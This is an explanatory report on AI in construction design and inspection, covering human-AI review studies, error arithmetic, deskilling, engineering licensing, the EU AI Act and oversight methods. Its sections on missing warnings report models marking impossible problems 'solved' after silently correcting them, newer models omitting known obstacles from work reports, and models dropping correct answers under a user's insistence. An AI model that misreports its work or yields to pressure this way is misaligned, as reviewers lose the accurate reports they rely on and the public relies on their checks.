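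Calculation is also a small part of the job. Rustell (2025) estimates in *Could AI design a bridge?* that analysis and calculations make up about 15% of the design process, compared with 20% for finding information and 25% for writing reports. An AI that calculates perfectly can still get the design wrong if it uses an outdated soil report.

### What happens when people check a better system

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a unit based on how much results vary. But they did worse, by 0.23, than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Margondai and colleagues highlight that the result depended on which of the two was better. When the person was better, the combination beat the person alone by 0.46, and when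 the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54.

Most of those experiments used simple systems that predate today's models. The overall loss also disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also covered the AI working alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35.

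People working with AI can do much worse than the AI alone. Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment on medical diagnosis in which doctors had a median score of 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a contest to forecast how business ventures would turn out, in which combining the best human's predictions with the best model's did not improve on the model's alone.

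A mistaken reviewer can even lead an AI to reject a right answer. Apostolakis and colleagues gave the models a student's correct solution with a message from the student insisting it was wrong. On problems they had solved themselves, the models rejected the correct solution in 1.6% to 50.0% of cases, depending on the model. The researchers did not test the same solutions with a neutral question, so the student's insistence may not have caused all of these rejections. Still, an engineer who has lost the skill to recognise a sound girder might get the software to agree that it is unsafe.

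These studies are good evidence that a human reviewer does not always help, but weaker evidence about rare failures. If one case in a hundred is unusual, an experiment with 30 cases has only about a 26% chance of including any, so a reviewer who is useful only in those cases would look useless. Vaccaro and colleagues also say that their estimates do not show how working with AI affects skill over time.

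### Counting the errors

Suppose a group of firms makes 100,000 design decisions, 99% of them ordinary and 1% novel. All the figures here are invented. The AI errs in 0.1% of the ordinary cases and 20% of the novel ones, making 99 and 200 errors, or 299 in total. A skilled reviewer catches 70% of them and leaves about 90, while a deskilled reviewer catches 10% and leaves about 269. Engineers working without AI err in 1% of all cases, making 1,000 errors.

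Using AI cuts errors by almost three-quarters, even with the deskilled reviewer. But losing the skill triples the errors that remain, from about 0.09% of decisions to 0.27%. Which effect matters more depends on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Errors with AI alone | With a deskilled reviewer | With a skilled reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 299 | 269 | 90 |
| 5% of cases are novel, not 1% | 1,095 | 986 | 329 |
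| AI makes a tenth as many errors | 30 | 27 | 9 |
| Skilled reviewer catches only 30% of errors in novel cases | 299 | 269 | 170 |
| Reviewers also spoil 1 right answer in 500 | 299 | 469 | 289 |

The threefold ratio stays the same however good the AI becomes, because it depends only on the reviewers, one of whom misses 90% of the errors and the other 30%. But skill prevents 179 errors in the original example and only 18 if the AI makes a tenth as many errors. If an error costs $50,000 to fix, keeping reviewers skilled is worth about $90 per decision in the first case and $9 in the second. Better AI therefore weakens the economic case for skill, although preventing an error that could kill someone is worth far more than $50,000.

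The comparison with unaided engineers depends most on the share of novel cases. Novel cases are 1% of the decisions but produce two-thirds of the AI's errors. If they made up 5%, the AI alone would do worse than the engineers, and the deskilled reviewer would barely bring the total back below 1,000 errors. This assumes engineers still err in 1% of cases when more of the work is novel, which is generous to them.

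The last row of the table favours the superiority argument. The original figures assume that reviewers never replace a right answer with a wrong one. There are 99,701 right answers, and the skilled reviewer's benefit disappears if she spoils about one in 480 of them. The deskilled reviewer's benefit disappears at about one in 3,300. Participants in the bracket experiments rejected right advice about a quarter of the time, although their adviser was wrong far more often than the one in the table. A reviewer does less harm if her objection leads to another check instead of an immediate change.

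Dividing the work between AI and engineers may be better than having engineers review all of it. Suppose the AI handles the ordinary cases alone and makes 99 errors, while engineers handle the 1,000 novel cases and get 100 wrong. The total of 199 errors is better than deskilled review but worse than skilled review. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they caution that this does not prove the division caused the improvement. But recognising which cases are novel takes much of the skill that engineers may lose.

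The work can also be divided by step. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates the probability that part of a structure will fail. AI agents set up the problem, choose a method and write the code, and the user confirms or corrects key decisions. An ordinary program produces every number, which guards against invented numbers, but the user has to know enough to notice a badly described load.

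The example also assumes that firms will still have skilled reviewers. Chandra and colleagues note that some of their problems would recently have made good first projects for young researchers but are now suitable only as exercises. If the same happens to work on ordinary girders, firms could have 70% reviewers for one generation and 10% reviewers after that.

### Unusual conditions and missing warnings

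The novel cases in construction might include an old mine under a foundation or a crane load that no code anticipates. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, found that good results on standard problems are weak evidence of good performance on harder ones. On 52 standard mechanics problems, 11 of 13 models solved at least 45. On 25 problems in which two kinds of behaviour interact, such as a beam resting on a bed that can push it up but cannot hold it down, scores ranged from 0 to 25.

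But GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 in each of three runs. For the best models, 20% may be far too high an estimate of the error rate in novel cases if only the calculation is new. It is more believable when the difficulty is working out what is happening in the ground. The one physics problem that GPT-6 Astra failed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and none of the other models solved it either. Engineers reason backwards in a similar way when they have to find out why a wall moved more than they predicted. The Nicoll Highway team did this badly, so having a human reviewer does not guarantee success.

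An AI can also notice a flaw without reporting it clearly. Yang and Wang made 30 of their problems impossible by changing one fact in each. In one, the correct calculation shows that the end of a beam rises by 3.49 millimetres, but the gauge reading given in the problem is 2.84 millimetres downward. Three recent Anthropic models failed to reject an impossible problem in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of those 12, the model stated the flaw and solved a corrected version, but still gave the status as "solved". In five of those 11, the correction appeared in the text but not in the structured data that another program would read.

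An engineer who read the whole reply would see the contradiction and might ask whether the gauge was broken or the ground was behaving unexpectedly. If her software showed only a green tick, she would have no reason to ask.

Changing the answer format helped. Yang and Wang let four models choose "flawed" as a status and asked them to name the defect. One model went from rejecting 12 of the 30 impossible problems to rejecting all 30, but three of the four solved fewer of the valid problems than before.

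Newer models' reports are not necessarily more complete. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented two models that scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", according to OpenAI's system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In design work, an AI that could not open a borehole file might use typical soil values instead and produce a flawless calculation from them without mentioning the substitution.

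Incomplete reports make skilled reviewers less effective too. Suppose half of the 299 errors are hidden because the AI left something out, and the skilled reviewer catches only 20% of those. She then misses about 164 errors instead of 90. She still has an advantage over the deskilled reviewer, because she knows that a foundation report should mention groundwater and may notice when one doesn't.

### Shared mistakes and outages

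An error rate also doesn't show whether mistakes happen separately or all at once. Suppose 50 firms each have a 2% chance of misjudging a new type of bridge bearing. If their mistakes are independent, on average one firm will get it wrong. If all 50 rely on the same model, there is a 98% chance that none of them gets it wrong and a 2% chance that all of them do. The average is still one firm, but in the second case a region might have to close dozens of bridges in the same month.

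Shared mistakes also make second opinions less useful. If two independent checkers each miss 10% of errors, only 1% get past both, but 10% still get through if the checkers use the same model and miss the same errors. Using a different model for each may not solve this. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models from different families can make similar errors.

Running the same model again as a check has limits too. Qin and colleagues gave each AI agent three attempts at each of 50 tasks with complications such as missing information or conflicting requirements. Their figures imply that about half of the failed attempts were on tasks that the agent failed all three times, so repeating those tasks would not have produced a right answer to compare with the wrong one.

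A shared mistake is much easier to correct than fifty engineers' separate misunderstandings. Once someone finds it, the developer can correct it for every firm, and firms with good records can look up the affected designs. But someone has to find it first, most likely a person whose judgement did not come from the model.

Outages are a weaker reason to keep skills, at least in design. If the software fails for a week, most design work can wait, and a firm can pay for a second supplier. The danger is that a firm with a deadline will carry on by hand. Suppose 2% of the 100,000 decisions fall during outages and engineers make them by hand, with skilled engineers getting 1% wrong and deskilled ones 5%. The skilled firms end up with about 108 errors in total and the deskilled firms with about 364, more than a quarter of which come from the outages.

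A supplier can also disappear for good. Rustell warns that users who cannot check an AI system depend on the company that made it, which may be a young startup. Unlike the Sleipner designers, engineers who had never learned another method would have to wait for a new supplier before continuing.

### Decisions that have no correct answer

Counting errors works only for questions that have a right answer. Suppose a road authority can afford either to strengthen one busy bridge or to keep two small rural ones open. Strengthening the busy bridge would save drivers 1,000 hours a week, but closing the rural bridges would make ambulance journeys 25 minutes longer for 300 people. An AI can estimate both effects better than any engineer, but no calculation shows how many hours of drivers' time would justify the longer ambulance journeys.

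*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) argues that people can see what matters morally in a situation in ways that no set of rules could capture. Its main examples are military. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss a reason not to attack. The paper adds that if developers could write this ability down as rules, the machines would probably already have it.

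That argument works better against software that follows written rules than against AI that learns from examples, which also picks up patterns nobody has written down. A better reason to leave the choice to people is that residents can question a road authority, and voters can replace the politicians who oversee it. Even if an AI correctly predicted what the residents would want, they might reasonably object that nobody had asked them.

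The engineer still needs some skill here, because software can make such a choice without anyone noticing. A program that minimises total travel time already puts the 300 people at a disadvantage, and the authority may see only a ranked list of repairs. Someone has to ask what the program was minimising. Margondai and colleagues distinguish setting goals from checking results, and argue that handing over work may well weaken people's checking but does not obviously weaken their goal-setting. The need to choose between values is therefore a stronger argument for keeping humans in authority than for having engineers practise girder calculations.

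### What agency is worth to the worker

People may also value agency for its own sake. Two superintendents might finish identical bridges on the same day, with the same pay and safety record, though one decided how to use her crews and the other passed on a program's instructions. Anyone who thinks the first had the better job accepts that agency is worth something apart from its results. The Norwegian builders who feared losing the ability to build a house from scratch seem to have felt this. But some people would happily take the second job if it let them go home an hour earlier.

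Measures that help people use AI well can also make them feel less in control. Margondai and colleagues describe their own earlier research, which included data from 557 decision-makers in organisations. They found that features that made an AI more transparent helped people judge when to trust it, but reduced some people's sense of autonomy, depending on their personality. For example, an engineer who has to read the AI's explanation for every girder may make better decisions but enjoy her job less.

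The people under a bridge have a stronger claim to safety than its engineer has to satisfying work. In the original example, letting engineers work without AI would mean 1,000 errors where skilled review leaves 90, and making the job more interesting could not justify that. But skilled review also leaves fewer errors than AI alone, so the engineer's use of her judgement makes the public safer. This would no longer hold if the AI became so reliable that even a skilled reviewer spoiled more answers than she corrected. Engineers would then have to give up changing girder sizes, but they could still help decide what to build, and a superintendent could still choose between two crews who would do the job equally well.

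## Who must answer for a decision that AI shaped?

Software cannot lose a licence, pay damages or go to prison, so the law holds a person or firm responsible for what the software produces. Some rules require that person to understand and control the work, but others require only a signature. Stricter rules would help engineers who can reject a design but cannot explain it. They would do less for superintendents who know the program is wrong but cannot overrule it, because few such rules apply to superintendents.

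### Responsible charge in the United States

Each American state licenses its own engineers, and the licensing boards belong to the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes model laws that states can adopt or adapt. NCEES's *Model Law* (2023) defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision" of engineering work. Reihaneh Samsami of the University of New Haven reports in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects* that the 2025 edition instead requires full professional knowledge of and control over the work, including the ability to answer questions about the decisions. The 2025 definition is harder to satisfy when an engineer uses AI. She might claim to have supervised a program because she entered the span and the loads, but she would also have to be able to explain why a flange is 25 millimetres thick.

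NCEES's *Model Rules* set four conditions for an engineer to seal a design. The client must have asked the engineer or her firm for the work. She must have supervised its preparation and contributed before it was complete, and she must have reviewed the final version. She must also have had the authority to make any necessary changes, and have made them.

Suppose an engineer enters the ground conditions and loads for a bridge one evening, and the software delivers a complete set of drawings and calculations by morning. If she reviews them for a day and corrects what is wrong, she clearly meets three of the conditions. It is doubtful that she meets the condition about supervising the preparation, because she contributed only the starting data. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers, calls for the engineer to take an active part from conception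 to completion, which would rule out someone who first sees the design when it is finished. The Nebraska Administrative Code's *Direct Supervision of Work* similarly requires continuous examination and direction "throughout the development of the work". She could come closer to these standards by having the software stop for her approval after it produces the layout, and again after it calculates the forces, before it sizes anything.

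The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors goes further. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) require an engineer who uses AI to be able to reproduce its output without any AI program. For a simple girder, that means working out the bending moment, wL²/8, and checking the steel against it. The rule is less clear when AI has picked one layout out of ten thousand. The engineer could analyse the chosen layout with ordinary software, but she could not repeat the search. Read literally, the rule would let her use AI only for work she could have done without it, which would exclude some of its most valuable uses.

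The rules come close to requiring engineers to keep their skills, but nobody routinely tests whether they have. To renew a licence under the NCEES model, an engineer needs 15 hours of professional development a year. She can earn them at webinars and conferences, and a patent counts for ten hours. None of this requires her to show that she can still size a girder by hand. A licensing board is most likely to find out that she can't when it investigates a complaint, which may be after the bridge is built.

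Other American statements on AI have less legal force. Under a position statement in NCEES's *Policy manual* (2025), engineers must independently check an AI's output before they use it, and must not use AI to work outside their competence. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) passed this statement on to the state's engineers, but noted that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors treats AI software as a tool that its rules do not directly ban.

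In *Policy Statement 573* (2024), the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), a professional society with no licensing power, gives two reasons for keeping engineers responsible: AI cannot replace an engineer's training, experience and judgement, and it cannot be held accountable. The first reason supports giving engineers real control over decisions, but it weakens as AI improves. The second would still apply if AI made fewer mistakes than any engineer. On its own, though, it would justify only requiring an engineer's signature, because a licensing board can punish an engineer who signed a design without understanding it as easily as one who understood it and got it wrong.

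*Section 6703* of the California Business and Professions Code defines responsible charge as independent control and direction of the work, and excludes financial liability from the definition. A firm's insurer may pay for a failed girder while the engineer who sealed the drawings loses her licence.

A licence also gives an engineer some power to resist being overruled. The *Model Rules* require her to notify her employer or client, and any other appropriate authority, if someone overrules her judgement in a way that endangers the public. A manager who insists on the software's girder despite such a danger therefore knows that the engineer must report it. A superintendent who objects to the software's choice of crew usually has no engineering licence, so she lacks both that duty and the bargaining power it gives.

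### The team leader at the bridge

Federal bridge inspection rules protect human control by requiring a qualified team leader to be at the bridge and take an active part in the inspection at all times. Samsami searched the rules and found no mention of artificial intelligence, automation or drones. Even if software proposes the rating, the owner must still send a team leader to the bridge.

Visiting the bridge keeps inspectors in practice at examining real structures and lets them notice rust or a hollow sound that the photographs did not show. But the rule does not require the team leader to rate the deck before she sees the software's rating. She could spend the day operating the drone, accept every proposed rating, and arguably still have taken an active part. Team leaders must also pass an approved course and take 18 hours of refresher training every five years, but the training need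 not include rating a bridge without software.

### What surveyors have to write down

The RICS standard for surveyors relies on written reasons. It has applied to all members and regulated firms since 9 March 2026 (RICS, 2026). It covers any AI output with a material effect on a surveying service, such as a recommendation about which part of a building to investigate for a fault (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025).

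For each such output, a named, qualified surveyor must prepare or supervise a written decision on whether it is reliable enough to use, and must accept responsibility for using it. The decision must state the assumptions, any concerns and the reasons for them, and whether anything could reduce those concerns. Suppose AI examines photographs of an old wall and finds no serious cracks. The surveyor might write that the result is unreliable at the north corner because ivy hides it, and that somebody should cut back the ivy and look. Writing this takes more thought than signing a form, although a hurried surveyor could paste the same paragraph into every report.

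The standard relaxes this requirement when AI produces outputs in large numbers. Firms remain accountable for each output, but they only have to check random samples at regular intervals, and the standard sets no minimum sample size. Suppose software assesses 2,000 photographs and gets 20 wrong. A surveyor who checks 100 at random will find one error on average, and has about a 36% chance of finding none. A firm can therefore use sampling to estimate how often its software fails, but most of the individual errors will remain.

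Before using AI, firms must tell clients in writing when and why they will use it, how to contest its use, and whether clients can opt out. Firms must also ask the software's supplier about its training data and about the type and extent of the supplier's liability. If the supplier refuses to answer, the firm must record the missing information as a risk, but it may still buy the product.

### Designers and institutions in Britain

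Britain has no direct equivalent of responsible charge because it does not license engineers in general. With a few exceptions, such as work on large reservoirs, anyone may call themselves an engineer and design a structure. Engineers earn the protected title of Chartered Engineer through bodies such as the Institution of Civil Engineers and the Institution of Structural Engineers. An institution can expel a member who takes on work beyond her competence, but it cannot stop her from practising.

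British law instead puts duties on designers. Under the Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015, a designer is anyone who prepares or changes a design, or arranges for someone under their control to do so. Designers must have the skills, knowledge and experience for the job. They must also eliminate, as far as is reasonably practicable, foreseeable risks to the people who will build, maintain and use the structure. Since October 2023, English building regulations have also required designers to take all reasonable steps to ensure that a building built to their design would comply with the rules. A firm that includes an AI-designed girder in its own drawings has prepared a design, so it could not escape these duties by blaming the software.

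The designer in this legal sense is usually a firm, which makes it harder for a company to blame one employee for a decision that its software and deadlines largely determined. For the same reason, no individual engineer has to be able to explain the girder, as long as the firm as a whole is competent. If everyone in the office assumes that someone else understands the software, the firm may fall short of its duty without any of them noticing.

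The technical approval procedure for British trunk-road bridges goes further, requiring a separate organisation to check the most complex designs using its own calculations. This check would probably catch a girder with wrongly clamped ends, whether an engineer or an AI made the mistake. For a simple structure, the checker can be another engineer from the same team.

### What the EU AI Act covers

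The European Union regulates the AI itself as well as the people who use it. Its AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, bans some uses, sets detailed duties for uses it classes as high-risk, and requires transparency for some others. Samsami examines the Act as amended by Regulation 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026. The amendment postponed the main duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as lifts, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

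In a 2025 RICS survey of more than 2,200 professionals, only 11% named regulatory and legal uncertainty as a barrier to using AI, the lowest figure for any barrier. Samsami thinks the figure is low because firms have not examined their legal position, not because they understand it.

Software that rates the condition of a bridge is not on the high-risk list. The entry on critical infrastructure covers safety components used to manage and operate digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. It does not mention bridges, tunnels or buildings, and it does not cover design or inspection. The Act's wording supports Samsami's reading for a program that proposes a rating for an engineer to consider. The answer is less certain for a system that measures a bridge's movement and automatically closes the road, because such a system could count as a safety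 component in managing traffic.

The list's entry on managing workers covers AI that allocates tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or that monitors and evaluates people's performance. Some systems on the list can be exempt from the high-risk duties if they do only a narrow or preparatory task, but a system that profiles individuals never can. A program that assigns a crane operator to difficult lifts because of her past speed is therefore high-risk. One that considers only her certificates and her availability that day has a better case for falling outside the entry.

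Samsami puts the scoring of subcontractors in the same category. This classification holds for a self-employed bricklayer, whose score is a judgement about one person. It is less convincing for a company with forty employees, because the rule against exemptions applies only to profiling of natural persons (human beings, not companies). The subcontractor that lost a job because another trade handed over the site late might get no protection if it is a company. An individual significantly harmed by a high-risk system's output can ask the firm using the system to explain its role and the main elements of the decision.

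The Act has banned the use of AI to infer emotions at work since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Detecting fatigue for safety looks lawful, because the introductory text of the original Act excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from emotions, and gives as an example systems that detect tiredness in professional pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. Samsami, however, considers it unresolved whether a system that detects fatigue in an excavator cab qualifies for the safety exception. The system's developer would have a weaker legal case if it also reported that the operator seemed angry or bored.

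### What Article 14 asks of human oversight

For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design the AI so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely. Unusually for a law, the article names automation bias and requires the design to help overseers stay aware of it. Article 26 requires the firm using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

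This requires more than a signature. The crew-allocation program that sent an inexperienced crew to a girder lift over water would need a working override, and whoever oversaw the program would need the authority to use it. But the Act does not require this person to be on site. The contractor might comply on paper by appointing a manager at head office who starts work at nine, while the superintendent, who knows the job best, would still be unable to change the crew for a lift at seven.

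Article 14 also sets no minimum review time and no limit on decisions per reviewer, although Samsami cites research in which required human review often fails. The article applies only to high-risk systems, so it gives the inspector no right to override a bridge-rating program. Her authority to do so has to come from her employer or other laws.

### One purchase with five legal positions

Samsami illustrates these differences with an imaginary contractor repairing a highway bridge. The contractor buys one AI platform from one supplier and uses five of its agents, which are programs that can consult documents and carry out tasks.

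| Agent's task | Legal position, according to Samsami |
|---|---|
| Checks documents against the specification | EU transparency duties only |
| Rates the bridge's condition | Outside the EU high-risk list; in the US, the team-leader rule and responsible charge apply |
| Allocates crews and scores subcontractors | High-risk in the EU, with no exemption |
| Checks protective equipment and infers operators' fatigue | High-risk in the EU; the fatigue module also raises the question of the emotion ban |
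| Forecasts time and cost | No duty under any law reviewed |

Classifying the whole platform as high-risk would waste a contractor's effort on the forecasting agent, while classifying it by its bridge-rating function could lead the contractor to miss duties to its own workers. Samsami therefore recommends classifying each function separately, before use, and recording the date and a named owner.

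The example exaggerates a little because it combines two legal systems, and a real bridge normally falls under only one. In Europe, the rating and forecasting agents would both fall outside the high-risk list, so the five agents would have four different legal positions. In the United States, none of the rules Samsami reviewed regulates the software itself, and the main question would be which decisions belong to a licensed engineer or a team leader. Even four positions are too many for one label, so the recommendation still holds.

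The legal positions also depend little on how much harm an error could cause. The specification agent might invent a clause or misread a real one. The EU transparency rules, which have applied since 2 August 2026, can help an engineer know that she is dealing with AI, but not whether the clause exists. Samsami cites a 2025 study in which commercial legal research tools gave false answers to 17% to 33% of queries, even though they could look up source documents. Those tools predate the models of late 2026, and suppliers of construction AI publish no failure rates that would show how much has changed.

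Responsibility is weakest where one AI agent uses another's output, as when the forecasting agent sets a repair date from a rating that is too high. In the United States, the team leader answers for the rating, but no rule in Samsami's analysis makes anyone answer for the repair date. Samsami proposes making someone responsible for these hand-offs, as construction projects appoint someone to coordinate safety when several parties are involved. In Britain, the principal designer already does this for the work of different designers. A firm could add the hand-offs between agents to the principal designer's job, provided it also allowed time to check them.

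### Blame without control

Naming an owner can also be a way of choosing in advance whom to blame, as the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in a highly automated system can similarly take the moral and legal blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

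One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but a control panel light suggested it had closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misjudged the situation and made the accident worse. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off. Much of the attention afterwards went to the pilots' mistakes. Elish puts more weight on the automation, which had left them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude and then returned control to them in an emergency.

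The superintendent could easily end up in the same position. If she is too busy to review the next day's crew list, it takes effect anyway. If someone is then hurt during the lift, the program's log will show that she could have objected and did not. An investigator who reads only the log could conclude that she approved the crew.

Elish's cases come from cockpits and control rooms, where people had seconds or minutes to act. The cases do not show how often courts or employers blame the wrong person. Blame in construction does not always fall on the person nearest the machine. After the Nicoll Highway collapse, the committee of inquiry held a senior official, rather than the site engineer who had checked the computer, mainly responsible for failing to stop work.

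Engineers also have a good argument for personal liability. An engineer who could lose her licence over a girder has a strong reason to understand it before she seals the drawings, and to refuse to seal them if the firm won't give her the time. Without that threat, a firm under pressure could save money by letting people approve whatever the software produced.

The 1981 collapse at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City supports this argument, although it did not involve AI. Two walkways hung one above the other in the hotel's lobby. In the original design, long steel rods ran from the ceiling through the upper walkway to the lower one, so the nuts under the upper walkway held up only that walkway. The steel fabricator replaced each long rod with two shorter ones and hung the lower walkway from the upper, so those nuts had to hold up both walkways, which doubled the load on each nut. The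 engineering firm approved the drawings without working out the new load, and the connections gave way during a dance, killing 114 people.

The engineer who had sealed the structural drawings argued that fabricators customarily designed such connections. Missouri revoked his licence and his project engineer's, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 1988. Both engineers had the authority to reject the change and time to examine it, and the necessary calculation was simple, so they were not crumple zones in Elish's sense. An engineer who approves a connection designed by AI without checking it would be in much the same position.

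But the threat of liability gives engineers less reason to check the software's work as the software improves. Suppose one in 10,000 bridge girders sized by AI has a serious fault that will eventually come to light, and that an engineer who missed it would lose her licence, which would cost her $1 million. If a half-hour check catches 70% of such faults, each check is worth $70 to her, which may be enough to justify her time. If the software becomes ten times as reliable, the check is worth only $7. She may then skip it, even though the people under the bridge would still want her to check. No one appears to have compared how carefully engineers check AI output under stricter and looser liability rules, so the size of this effect is unknown.

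Personal liability also cannot make someone act if she lacks the power to do so. The threat of losing their licences gave the Hyatt engineers a reason to do a calculation they were free to do. A similar threat would give the superintendent a reason to refuse the crew, but she still could not get a change approved at seven, when head office is closed. If a contractor wants her to answer for the lift, it has to let her change the crew herself, without counting the override against her. Otherwise, whoever set the approval rule should answer for the lift.

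Developers may soon have to answer for more as well. The European Construction Industry Federation has opposed new layers of liability where authorities enforce existing law, firms document their use of AI and human experts can trace it. But the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Someone injured when a bridge fails could claim compensation from the developer of defective design software without proving that the developer was careless, though they would still have to show that the defect caused the injury. The directive covers losses suffered by individuals, not by businesses or public bodies, so a road authority that had to close a bridge would need to rely on its contracts to recover its own losses.

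## Which safeguards keep human judgement in real use?

Licensing boards, RICS and the EU all rely on a person reviewing what AI produces. That review protects the public only if the reviewer can find mistakes and do something about them.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on how officials should oversee algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, a rule that an agency can satisfy by having someone rubber-stamp the output. Fourteen emphasise the official's discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. All 41 assume that people can tell when to overrule an algorithm, but Green found that most research contradicts this. For example, police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times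 as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which inflated detention rates.

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects* draws on Green's work to argue that reviewers often lack the information, time or standing to exercise control. An engineer lacks information if she cannot see the borehole records, time if she has forty designs to approve in a morning, and standing if the project manager can ignore her. Lacking any one of these makes her review worthless. Green adds that a worthless review is worse than none, because it makes a faulty system look safe and shifts responsibility from the people who bought the system to the person reviewing it.

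Green's evidence comes mostly from courts, policing and welfare, where officials cannot test a prediction before acting on it, whereas an engineer can test a girder design with a formula. This difference matters because explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only when checking its answer took less effort than solving the problem, according to five studies (731 participants in total) cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026). Human review can also work outside engineering. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who used AI to check legal requirements one at a time caught most of its mistakes, and gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following its wrong advice.

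### Thirty checks for 400 designs

Suppose AI produces 400 steel connection designs a day, and a proper check of one takes 12 minutes. An engineer with six hours for checking can check 30 of them, or 7.5%. If 1% of the designs are wrong and she catches 70% of the errors in the designs she checks, checking at random will find an average of about 0.2 of the day's four errors (4 × 0.075 × 0.7). Checking every design would take 80 hours a day, which would require more than 13 engineers.

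She can find far more errors by choosing which connections to check. Suppose 40 of the 400 connections are unusual, perhaps because the beams meet at an odd angle, and those 40 contain three of the four errors. If she uses all 30 checks on them, she finds about 1.6 errors a day.

But some ordinary connections may be more dangerous than the unusual ones. Suppose 20 of them each hold up a whole floor. Errors in these 20 are rare, about one every 18 working days, but any one error could kill people. The engineer could check all 20 and use her remaining ten checks on unusual connections.

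| How she uses 30 checks | Errors found per day, out of 4 | Working days between floor-threatening errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.2 | 19 |
| All on unusual connections | 1.6 | 18 |
| 20 on critical connections, 10 on unusual ones | 0.6 | 60 |

The last plan finds fewer errors than the second but stops far more of the dangerous ones. A firm that judged its reviewers by how many errors they found would push them towards the wrong plan.

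Somebody has to recognise which connections are unusual or critical. The Sleipner engineers left that choice to software, which selected the wrong places. The engineer should therefore use the building's layout to choose the critical connections, rather than the AI's ranking. She should also check a few others at random, because otherwise nobody would notice if the ordinary connections became less reliable after a software update.

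The 70% detection rate is the least certain figure in this example, and few firms know their own rate. Green proposes that a public agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm, and then win public approval. An engineering firm could similarly test its reviewers by hiding 20 known errors among a month's designs. If they found only six, the firm would know it needed fewer designs to review, more reviewers or a better method. Many construction firms still lack a written oversight policy, and such a policy is of little use without a measured detection rate.

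### Thinking before the answer appears

The Institution of Structural Engineers points out that engineers used to spend most of their design time producing calculations, and that the slow pace gave them time to rethink the model they were using. Cognitive forcing is meant to restore some of that thinking by making people do something before they see or accept the machine's answer.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people online to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals and choose a replacement. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw them only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

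When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion from the start followed it 64% of the time and picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time. People using one of the three forcing methods followed it 48% of the time and were right 27% of the time. People who worked without AI were right on 49% of the same questions, so the forcing methods recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

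Over all the questions, however, forcing made no clear difference, as people got 57% right with it and 56% without it. These figures imply that when the AI was right, people did about five percentage points worse with forcing. That may be a good trade-off for a bridge, where accepting a bad design is far worse than rechecking a good one, but it would be a poor one for routine paperwork.

The three methods worked about equally well. When the advice was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, although the average difference in liking between forcing and simple explanations could be due to chance. The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy demanding mental work. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only where it is likely to improve the decision, which would mean the 30 connections the engineer has chosen, not all 400.

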